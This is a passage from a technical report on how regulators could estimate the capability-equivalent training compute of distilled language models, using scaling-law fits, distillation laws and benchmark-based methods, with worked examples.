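The rule also has to fix the architecture, the tokenizer and the training settings, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), because small differences can change the slope of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.093, close to that of one earlier study, while the Chinchilla study found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. If a student's loss above the irreducible level is 10 percent lower than a reference model's, the student counts as having about three times the reference model's compute with the lower exponent, and about twice with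 the higher one. Patel and Han found their results sensitive enough to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, that they tuned the rate at several model sizes before the main runs.

A simpler arrangement would be for one public body to train and release the reference models, so that laboratories only have to run the tests. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, about \$70 million for $10^{26}$ FLOP, a series of models that each use ten times the compute of the last, ending at $10^{25}$ FLOP, would cost roughly \$8 million, plus the cost of finding good settings. Extending the series to $10^{26}$ would bring the total to nearly \$80 million. A regulator enforcing the American threshold may therefore have to extrapolate from smaller models, which works only if the recipe's results keep improving with compute at the same rate beyond the largest model trained.

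## Calculating the figure from training loss

When the performance measure is loss, a regulator can use a formula to extend the reference curve beyond its largest model, then solve the formula for compute. The calculation has five steps.

1. Train a ladder of reference models by the reference recipe, from small ones up to the largest the budget allows.
2. Fit a scaling law to their losses.
3. Use the law to find the lowest loss that each amount of compute can achieve.
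4. Measure the student's loss on the same text.
5. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches that loss.

The last step takes minutes, but its result depends heavily on the fit from the second step. Two published fits to the same experiments produce figures for the example student that differ by a factor of about 20, with one above the European threshold and one below it.

### Fitting the reference curve

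DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, is the usual template for the first two steps. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

A ladder has to vary model size and training length separately. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, and a fit can't separate their effects. Hoffmann and colleagues varied them in two ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each. They also set nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and tried many sizes within each.

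Hoffmann and colleagues also found that each run needs its own learning-rate schedule, matched to its length. Training one long run and recording the loss at several points costs less, but the intermediate losses come out too high, which makes short training look less effective than it is. They believe this contributed to the error in the earlier OpenAI study, which favoured larger models.

They then fitted the formula from the previous section:

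$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

The irreducible loss $E$ is the loss an ideal predictor of the text would still have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. A computer search finds the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the fit with the Huber loss, an error measure that gives outliers less influence, and started the search from many different points in case it got stuck.

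The third step removes $N$ and $D$. Since $C = 6ND$, a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. Replacing $D$ with $C/(6N)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best split:

$$\frac{\alpha a}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta b}{D^{\beta}}$$

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and the law reduces to a curve in compute alone:

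$$L = E + K C^{-g}, \qquad g = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The constant $K$ follows from the fitted values:

$$K = 6^{g}\left(aG^{-\alpha} + bG^{\beta}\right), \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha a}{\beta b}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

### Solving for compute

If the student's loss is $L_S$, rearranging the curve gives its capability-equivalent compute:

$$A = \left(\frac{K}{L_S - E}\right)^{1/g}$$

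The denominator is the distance between the student's loss and the irreducible loss. In the Chinchilla fits, $g$ is between 0.15 and 0.18, so the exponent $1/g$ is around 6. Halving the distance multiplies $A$ by $2^{1/g}$, or about 50 to 90.

Differentiating the curve shows how an error in loss carries over to compute:

$$d \ln C = -\frac{dL}{g\,(L - E)}$$

The minus sign is there because a lower loss means more compute. A given error in loss has a larger effect the closer the student is to the floor, because $L - E$ is in the denominator. At the floor, the curve is flat, and models trained with vastly different amounts of compute have almost the same loss. This makes it hard to tell from the loss which of them the student matches. An error in $E$ matters as much as an error of the same size in the student's loss, since only the difference between them enters the formula.

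### Two fits to the same experiments

Suppose the example student, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, has a loss of 1.90 nats per token on the text used for the Chinchilla fit. The loss value is invented.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data points from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula to these points, got different constants from the published ones, and traced the difference to two causes. The original search had stopped too early because the program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, as the original team later confirmed. The original paper had also rounded its constants too coarsely. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a model trained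 on 100 billion tokens.

The more precise original values survive in comments in the paper's source file. The table works through all three sets of constants.

| | Original, as printed | Original, more precise | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $a$ | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $b$ | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
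| $g$ | 0.1535 | 0.1548 | 0.1783 |
| $K$ | 1,071 | 1,075 | 2,709 |
| $L_S - E$ | 0.21 | 0.2066 | 0.0828 |
| $A$ (FLOP) | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Equivalence ratio | 0.23 | 0.17 | 3.5 |

With the original constants, the student is equivalent to a model trained with a sixth to a quarter of the student's own $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. With the refit constants, it is equivalent to a model trained with three and a half times the student's own compute, which exceeds the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

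The two curves agree within the experiments' compute range but diverge above it. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, the more precise original constants and the refit both predict a loss of 2.553 for a compute-optimal model. Their predictions differ by 0.026 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 3,300 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, the original curve predicts 1.838 and the refit 1.912. The student's loss of 1.90 lies between those two values, so it passes the threshold only on the refit curve.

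The two fits also lead to opposite conclusions about whether the teacher helped. For the same model trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher, the original constants predict a loss of 1.850, so the student's loss of 1.90 would mean that distillation had made it worse. The refit predicts 1.926, which would mean that distillation had improved it. A loss of 1.926 corresponds to a capability-equivalent compute of $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the student's own compute because 100 tokens per parameter is well past the compute-optimal ratio. Under the refit, distillation therefore raises the student's figure by a factor of 4.6.

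The refit is more trustworthy because it matches the recovered data much better. It also implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The lower figure agrees with the two other methods in the original paper and with how DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model.

But the refit isn't reliable enough to settle a legal question. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with very few tokens per parameter, whose high losses the formula couldn't match. When they included all 245 runs, the estimate of $E$ rose to 1.89. That leaves the student only 0.01 above the floor and raises its capability-equivalent compute to about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times the American threshold. Even that number is barely meaningful, because the published $E$ has only two decimals, and rounding alone could make the result eight times lower or 35 times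 higher.

This barely affected the paper's own conclusions, because its purpose was to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and $E$ doesn't appear in the formula for that ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its recommendations on model size held up. That is only limited reassurance here, because a scaling law can correctly predict how best to divide compute between parameters and tokens and still give a poor estimate of the compute behind a given loss.

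### How quickly the estimate deteriorates

The next table uses the refit to show how $A$ changes as a student's loss approaches the floor of 1.817. The last column shows how much $A$ increases if the measured loss is 0.01 lower.

| Student's loss | $A$ (FLOP) | Effect of a loss 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.4 times |
| 1.95 | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.6 times |
| 1.90 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.1 times |
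| 1.85 | $3.8 \times 10^{27}$ | 7.7 times |
| 1.817 or lower | No finite value | |

Evaluating a finished model on enough text can make the random error in its loss much smaller than 0.01. The floor is the bigger problem. Besiroglu and colleagues give $E$ a standard error of 0.03, more than a third of the distance between the example student and the floor. (The fitted constants tend to err together, so one can't simply change $E$ and leave the rest alone. A later section deals with intervals.)

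The shape of the formula may also be wrong at larger scales. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described the original data well when fitted to the whole dataset. When the formula was fitted to smaller runs and tested on larger ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another set of training runs. The Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. With a sparser selection of runs, both errors were higher and the ratio between them rose to about four. The paper's own formula did far better than Chinchilla's with the sparse selection but only slightly better with the full set, so a new formula may not remove the need for large reference models.

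A regulator can check for this problem before using a curve by leaving the largest reference model out of the fit, predicting that model's loss from the others, and converting the error into compute. If the curve is off by 0.02 nats over a tenfold extrapolation, nobody should rely on it for a hundredfold one.

### Why the text has to match

The compute implied by a loss of 1.90 depends on the text and tokenizer used to measure it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to Chinchilla results on C4, a public collection of English web text, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, and got an $E$ of about 1.87. Anyone who measured the student's loss on the first text and looked it up on the C4 curve would get $5.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP instead of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$.

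The regulator should therefore fix a held-out sample of text before anyone tests the student, and measure the loss of the student and every reference model on it. The sample should come from the same source as the reference models' training data. Hoffmann and colleagues used training loss instead of test loss, which is acceptable when a model sees each passage only once. A student's training loss is unsuitable because a student trained on the teacher's probabilities minimises its difference from the teacher, not its error on the text.

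### A scaling law for distilled models

All of this requires a student that has already been trained, but Busbridge and colleagues, in the Apple study on distillation, offer a way to predict the student's loss beforehand. They trained all their models on C4, using separate parts of it for teachers and students. They trained the students only to match the teacher's probabilities, not to predict the actual next token.

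The researchers ran three sets of experiments. In the first, six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, taught students of many sizes at four main compute budgets. This showed how a student's size and training length affect its loss under a given teacher. In the second, the researchers kept four students fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data within four budgets. In the third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes, trained for various lengths, to cover as wide a range as possible. They fitted the final law to 697 distilled students and a separate law to 73 models trained without a teacher.

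The second set is the evidence that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Plotted against the teachers' losses, the students' losses followed a smooth curve, regardless of each teacher's combination of size and data.

For models without a teacher, Busbridge and colleagues added an exponent to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

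Their law for distilled students builds on it:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{M R^{\gamma'}}{L_T^{c_0}}$$

with

$$R = a'N_S^{-\alpha'} + b'D_S^{-\beta'}, \qquad M = \left(1 + x^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad x = \frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ and $D_S$ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached without a teacher. $M$, $R$ and $x$ are shorthand for parts of the formula, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants.

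The law gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a shortfall for imperfect imitation. $R$ shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, so a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher's loss. $M$ reduces the shortfall when the teacher is weak compared with the student, because a weak teacher is easy to copy, and it rises towards 1 as the teacher improves. Dividing by $L_T^{c_0}$ also makes the shortfall larger for better teachers. A better teacher therefore lowers the student's loss only if the teacher's own loss falls by more than the shortfall grows.

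An example student within the tested range has 1.82 billion parameters and trains on 36.4 billion tokens, which takes about $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The first law predicts a loss of 2.251 without a teacher. The table gives the predictions for different teachers, using the published constants. The third column assumes that the teacher was compute-optimal, and the fourth compares the student with the best split of compute between model size and data under the no-teacher law.

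| Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Teacher's compute (FLOP) | Student's equivalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.315 | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.53 |
| 2.2 | 2.247 | $6.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.04 |
| 2.1 | 2.205 | $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.183 | $7.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.156 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.176 | $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.2 |

The last two teachers are far stronger than any in the study, so those rows show only what the formula implies.

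These predictions don't fit Barnett's recurrence, in which a fixed share of the teacher's compute carries over to the student. Even for this one student, the share would have to vary with the teacher. It would be negative for the teacher with a loss of 2.3, 0.02 for the teacher at 2.2, about 0.12 at 2.1, and 0.06 at 2.0.

### Teachers that are too strong

In the table, the student's loss stops falling near a teacher loss of 1.7 and then rises. Busbridge and colleagues observed this reversal directly in smaller students. They also measured how far each student's probabilities were from its teacher's, and the distance grew with every improvement in the teacher.

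One explanation of why a more capable teacher can produce a worse student uses a simplified mathematical model. In it, the teacher and student build their answers from a list of components, and the student can use only the first part of the list. Each has a limited total weight to spread over its components. A more capable teacher puts some of its weight on components the student can't use, which leaves less for those the student can copy. The student imitates these smaller weights and does worse.

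Busbridge and colleagues found that longer training, as well as greater size, can make a teacher too strong for its student. Earlier work had described the effect in terms of size, with the best teacher being a fixed multiple of the student's size. That relation is a special case that holds when the teachers are compute-optimal.

A regulator therefore can't assume that a more capable teacher produces a student with higher capability-equivalent compute. But a developer who can choose among several teachers can use the law to pick the best one, so the regulator's forecast should allow for a well-chosen teacher unless the regulator knows which one the developer will use.

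### When ordinary training catches up

Distillation gives a student an early advantage that disappears with longer training. With a teacher loss of 2.1, the 1.82-billion-parameter student does better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher until both have trained on about 120 billion tokens. After that, the untaught model is ahead because it keeps improving, while the student can't get much better than its teacher. With a better teacher, whose loss is 2.0, the crossover comes at nearly 600 billion tokens. It also comes later for larger students, so large models gain more from distillation at a given budget.

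When Busbridge and colleagues checked their law for unlimited data, they found that a student with an ideally chosen teacher approaches the same loss as a model of the same size trained without one. They reason that distillation changes how a network learns but not what a network of that size can represent.

A model's size puts a ceiling on the figure. In the Chinchilla formula, a model with 100 billion parameters can't have a loss below $E + a/N^{\alpha}$, however it is trained. With the refit, that limit is 1.889, equivalent to $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The Apple law for models trained without a teacher gives a ceiling of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If either is right, no teacher could bring the example student to the American threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, as measured by loss. The original Chinchilla constants give a much higher ceiling, $6.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The argument also assumes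 plentiful data. With only 200 million tokens of text, Kim and colleagues' distilled student reached a loss below the estimated floor for single models of any size.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that if a suitable teacher already exists and its training compute is not counted, distillation often takes less compute than ordinary training to produce a model of a given size and loss. They report that it takes about three-quarters as much for a 500-million-parameter student with a loss of 2.4, and about half as much for a 10-billion-parameter student with a loss of 2.2. They attribute these savings to the case where the teacher's training is counted, but that must be a slip, because their main finding for that case is that ordinary training is always at least as efficient.

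That finding gives a second upper limit. If distillation never reaches a lower loss than ordinary training with the same total compute, then a student's capability-equivalent compute, measured by loss, shouldn't exceed its own compute plus its teacher's. The sum that Casper and colleagues recommend would therefore be a safe upper limit, though often a very loose one. For the student with a teacher loss of 2.1, the sum is $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and the capability-equivalent compute is $6.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

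### Forecasting the figure before training

A developer could use the two Apple laws to estimate $A$ while a training run is still being planned:

1. Measure the teacher's loss on the reference text.
2. Calculate $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the planned student would reach without a teacher.
3. Put both losses, with the student's size and number of training tokens, into the distillation law to get $L_S$.
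4. Find the compute at which the reference curve reaches $L_S$.

The teacher from the first section used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If it was compute-optimal, the Apple law for untaught models predicts that its loss is 1.532. The example student would reach a loss of 1.650 without a teacher and 1.625 with this one. (These losses are on Apple's scale, so they can't be compared with the invented 1.90.) The forecast is $A = 7.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, an equivalence ratio of 1.3. The best possible teacher would lower the student's loss to about 1.615 and raise $A$ to $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just short of the European threshold.

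That figure is far below the $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ that Barnett's recurrence gave for the same pair when half of the teacher's compute carried over. The forecast corresponds to a share of about 0.014 of the teacher's compute, less than half of what the student would need to reach the European threshold. It is therefore doubtful that the student would cross that threshold, which looked fairly certain under the recurrence.

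The forecast is no more conclusive. Busbridge and colleagues report prediction errors of up to about 1 percent. With an error of that size at a loss of 1.625, $A$ could be anywhere from $5 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. The error could also be considerably larger, because the student is about eight times larger than any model in the study and trains on about 20 times more tokens than the longest run.

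The paper's confidence intervals don't resolve this. They are very narrow for a law with so many constants, and the interval for $c_1$ runs from 522.6 to 522.6 over 4,096 repeated fits. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the implausibly narrow intervals in the Chinchilla paper to a search that stopped close to its starting point. Something similar may have happened here, but nobody seems to have checked.

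The constants also don't transfer to other settings. Busbridge and colleagues estimate an irreducible loss of 1.22 on C4, while the 2023 fit to C4 put it at 1.87. Different tokenizers could account for some of the difference, but so could the extra exponent $\gamma$, which changes how the curve bends beyond the data. Because the irreducible loss depends partly on the formula being fitted, a regulator can't look it up as a property of English text and would have to fit both laws to its own reference models. Fitting the distillation law takes more compute because it requires many teachers and students, but the regulator needs it only for forecasts, since it can measure a finished student's loss directly.

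### Where the law does not apply

The forecast requires a measurement of the teacher's loss. A developer can easily get this if it distils its own model or a model whose parameters are public. A developer that can only query a commercial model often can't see the token probabilities needed to calculate the loss, or sees them only for the few most likely tokens.

Distillation is also less effective when the student sees only some of the teacher's token probabilities. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each step, the student's loss rose by 0.11 nats, enough to cut its capability-equivalent compute by more than half. Giving the actual next token 30 percent of the weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of the original. A law fitted to pure distillation could therefore overestimate or underestimate capability-equivalent compute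 for a developer that uses a different mixture of teacher probabilities and actual tokens.

A more serious limitation is that the law covers only pretraining with a teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that learn from text the teacher wrote, but they tested no such students and say they can't be sure. Their models' scores on ordinary English tasks followed the loss closely, but most of the models did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. C4 contains too little of the right material to teach those skills.

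DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student falls outside this range because the law has no term for the quality of R1's worked solutions or for the student's earlier pretraining. Even a perfect forecast of the student's loss on web text would not show how much better it became at solving problems.

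## Calculating the figure from benchmark scores

Developers usually release a student model with a list of benchmark scores and no usable loss figure. A regulator can still calculate capability-equivalent compute if it has scores for models trained from scratch. The methods differ in the scores they require. Compute-equivalent gain requires scores on one shared benchmark for the student and a family of reference models. Observational scaling laws require scores on the same set of benchmarks for every model. The statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have been tested on overlapping sets of them.

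### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Five points on one test may be worth more than five points on another, so they converted every improvement into training compute:

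1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute $C$, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance $p^*$ with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the model would have needed to reach $p^*$ without the technique.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$ to get the compute-equivalent gain.

If the technique is distillation, $C'$ is the student's capability-equivalent compute, $A$. The gain is then almost equal to the equivalence ratio. They differ only because the student's own compute also includes the distillation step, which adds about 0.03 percent for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student.

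The third step can be a direct comparison. If the student outperforms a larger model trained without a teacher from the same family, then $A$ is at least the larger model's compute. With three or more reference models, one can fit a curve $P = f(C)$ and invert it to get $A = f^{-1}(p^*)$.

One of their examples is Orca, which Microsoft distilled from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, so they took ChatGPT's training compute as the equivalent. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so they assumed it lay between GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and a tenth of their estimate for GPT-4. That range is 4 to 24 times Orca's compute, and they chose its geometric midpoint, about 10 times. Pistillo and Villalobos use Orca as evidence for their tenfold discount, so that part of their case depends on the midpoint of an assumed range.

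A fitted curve can overstate the gain where the reference curve is nearly flat. Google made Minerva by training its PaLM models further on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute and got a gain of 5 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They consider some of the fitted values implausibly high. The direct comparison on MATH supports only a gain of more than 67, because the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model with 67 times as many parameters.

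### A recent application

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, used the same approach to value retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant passages before it answers. They trained five models from scratch and tested them on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, with and without retrieval from the training data. Retrieval isn't distillation, but the calculation would be the same for a student. To the scores without retrieval they fitted

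$$y = 0.25 + \frac{0.6907}{1 + \exp\left[-0.7968\,\log_{10}\left(C / 2.48\times10^{22}\right)\right]}$$

where $y$ is the share of correct answers. The curve starts at 0.25, the score from guessing among four options, and levels off at 0.9407, their figure for the highest achievable score. Solving for compute gives

$$A = 2.48\times10^{22} \times 10^{\,\ln\left[u/(1-u)\right]/0.7968}, \qquad u = \frac{y - 0.25}{0.6907}$$

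The table gives their results. The last column is the author's own calculation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score alone | Score with retrieval | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Published gain | Gain with both scores read from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.64 \times 10^{21}$ | 48.7 | 60.6 | $2.98 \times 10^{22}$ | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| $1.90 \times 10^{22}$ | 60.2 | 69.4 | $1.36 \times 10^{23}$ | 7.2 | 4.9 |
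| $7.04 \times 10^{22}$ | 66.2 | 74.1 | $3.34 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| $1.74 \times 10^{23}$ | 71.1 | 77.8 | $7.35 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| $7.34 \times 10^{23}$ | 76.3 | 81.9 | $2.11 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published gains average 4.9. They rise and then fall, and Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps less as models grow. Part of that pattern comes from how they calculated the gain. They read the equivalent compute from the curve but divided it by the compute each model actually used, and the models don't lie exactly on the curve. The smallest and largest models scored below it, which makes their gains look small. If the curve is used to convert both scores to compute, the gain falls from 7.8 to about 4 and then stays there. This changes the gain but not $A$, the figure to which a legal threshold would apply.

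The gain also depends on the subject. It averages 2.5 in the humanities, 6.2 in science and mathematics, and 9.3 in a mixed category that includes medicine.

The extended curve reaches the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP at an MMLU score of 86.4 percent and the American threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP at 90.4 percent, only four points higher. The largest model used about a fourteenth of the European threshold, so even the lower score is a considerable extrapolation.

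### Observational scaling laws

Training a family of reference models is expensive, but hundreds of models are already public. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to use them together, even though their developers trained them differently. The method assumes that all models draw on the same few underlying capabilities and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

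The analysis used the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight common tests. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores along which models differ most, reduced the eight scores to three factors. The first factor is roughly general ability and explains nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Together the three factors explain about 97 percent of the variation.

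Within a family, the first factor rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This makes it possible to express any model's performance in the compute of a chosen reference family:

1. Calculate the model's factors, $S_m$, from its test scores.
2. Choose a target test. Across all the models, fit the weighted sum of factors that best predicts the target score through an S-shaped curve: $P_m = \beta \cdot S_m + \alpha$.
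3. Within the reference family $f$, fit a straight line between this sum and compute: $P = w_f \log C + b_f$.
4. Solve the line for the compute at which the family reaches the model's value:

$$\log \bar{C}_{m,f} = \frac{P_m - b_f}{w_f}$$

Ruan and colleagues define $\bar{C}_{m,f}$, the "$f$-equivalent FLOPs" of model $m$, as the FLOPs a model in family $f$ would need to match $m$. This is probably the closest published measure to capability-equivalent compute, with the family as the reference recipe. But the weights $\beta$ come from the target test, so the same student can have one figure for mathematics and another for general knowledge.

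The method doesn't require the student's own training compute, so it also works for commercial models whose developers keep that figure secret. When fitted to weaker models, it predicted the performance of stronger ones fairly well, and 12 well-chosen models gave about the same accuracy as 47. The researchers published their predictions before checking them against 20 new models.

The reference family limits how high the figure can reliably go. Ruan and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 2, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Suppose a student's $P_m$ is 0.6 above that model's, and $P_m$ rises by 1.2 across the family for every tenfold increase in compute (both values are invented). The student's capability-equivalent compute is $10^{0.6/1.2} = 3.2$ times the largest model's compute, or $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Reaching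 the European threshold requires extending the line to 12 times the largest model's compute.

Distilled models in the wider sample do limited harm because they influence the factors and the weights, while only the reference family determines how much compute a given gain corresponds to. A regulator could therefore fit the factors to a mix of public models without letting teachers affect the conversion to FLOP.

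Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor principal component analysis extracts from benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size, and that the method treats measurement error as capability. Kearns's alternative lets size influence capabilities and capabilities influence scores, while allowing for error, and it predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately. It may be less suitable for distilled students, though, because it assumes that capability depends on size, which could pull the estimate for a small, unusually strong student down towards the level of ordinary small models.

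Other extensions account for differences between model families. *Sloth* (2024) fits a small set of skills shared across tests and families, because a single scaling law typically can't predict all models' performance accurately. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for differences between families, and for correlations between test scores. Both are designed to predict scores from training inputs, so a regulator would have to invert them to get $A$.

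### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both methods described so far need scores for the student and the reference models on the same benchmarks. Published scores are rarely that complete. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, which sets out the statistical model behind Epoch AI's index, had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

They fill the gaps with a logistic curve:

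$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

In this formula, $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (not its compute), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer search finds the values of $C_m$, $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ that best fit all the scores at once.

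Suppose the fit gives two benchmarks the same slope of 4 and difficulties of 1.5 and 2.2. A student that took only the easier one and scored 73 percent has a capability of

$$1.5 + \frac{\ln(0.73/0.27)}{4} = 1.75$$

A reference model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 14 percent also gets a value of 1.75. The two models are equally capable by this measure, although they have no test in common. The comparison works because other models took both benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder the second one is.

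The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix it by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a different scale, so coefficients from the paper don't apply to it without conversion. Ho and colleagues also leave out models with three or fewer benchmark results, which would exclude a student model whose developer published only a couple of scores.

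A single capability number doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The paper cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second factor, "Claudiness", which corresponds to strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. A student that learned mostly mathematics from its teacher could also do better on some benchmarks and worse on others than its capability number predicts.

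### Converting a capability score to compute

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute $F$ by

$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

where $k$ is the gain from more compute and $b$ is the quality of the training method. If the student has capability $C_S$ and a reference model trained with $F_R$ has capability $C_R$, then under the reference model's recipe

$$A = F_R \, e^{(C_S - C_R)/k}$$

With their average $k$ of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 0.39 units of capability.

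GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in July 2024, is a useful example, although OpenAI hasn't said whether a larger model taught it. Its capability in the paper is 1.66, and that of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, is 1.60. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The conversion gives

$$A = 2\times10^{25} \times e^{0.06/0.168} = 2.9\times10^{25}$$

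This is how much compute would have been needed with GPT-4's 2023 methods. Applying a law that compares models with the training methods of their own time requires the value of $b$ for July 2024. Without a from-scratch model of that date, $b$ can only be estimated by assuming how fast methods improved. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, 16 months of progress divides the figure by $g^{1.33}$. At the paper's central estimate of sixfold a year, $A$ falls to $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

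Any rate above about 2.2 times a year puts GPT-4o mini below the European threshold. The paper's range includes rates above and below that figure, so the index doesn't establish whether the model meets the threshold. A regulator could avoid assuming a rate by testing a from-scratch reference model from about the same date, if one exists and its developer has published its compute.

The estimate is also uncertain because the slope differs between Llama generations. For a student 0.2 units above the reference model, the lowest slope (0.12) implies 5.3 times the reference model's compute, and the highest (0.20) implies 2.7 times.

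### A worked case

The DeepSeek student built from Llama 3.1 8B can be compared with two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B itself and Llama 3.3 70B. Meta trained both on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Wani and colleagues collected the scores, and the calculation is the author's own.

| | Compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 30.4 | 10.0 |
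| Llama 3.3 70B | $6.55 \times 10^{24}$ | 46.7 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek's student | $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ (own) | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| $A$, straight line | | $8.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $8.3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| $A$, logistic curve | | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |

For the straight line, the science score rises by 16.3 points between the two Llama models, while compute rises by a factor of 8.75. The student is another 2.3 points higher, so

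$$A = 6.55\times10^{24} \times 8.75^{\,2.3/16.3} = 8.9\times10^{24}$$

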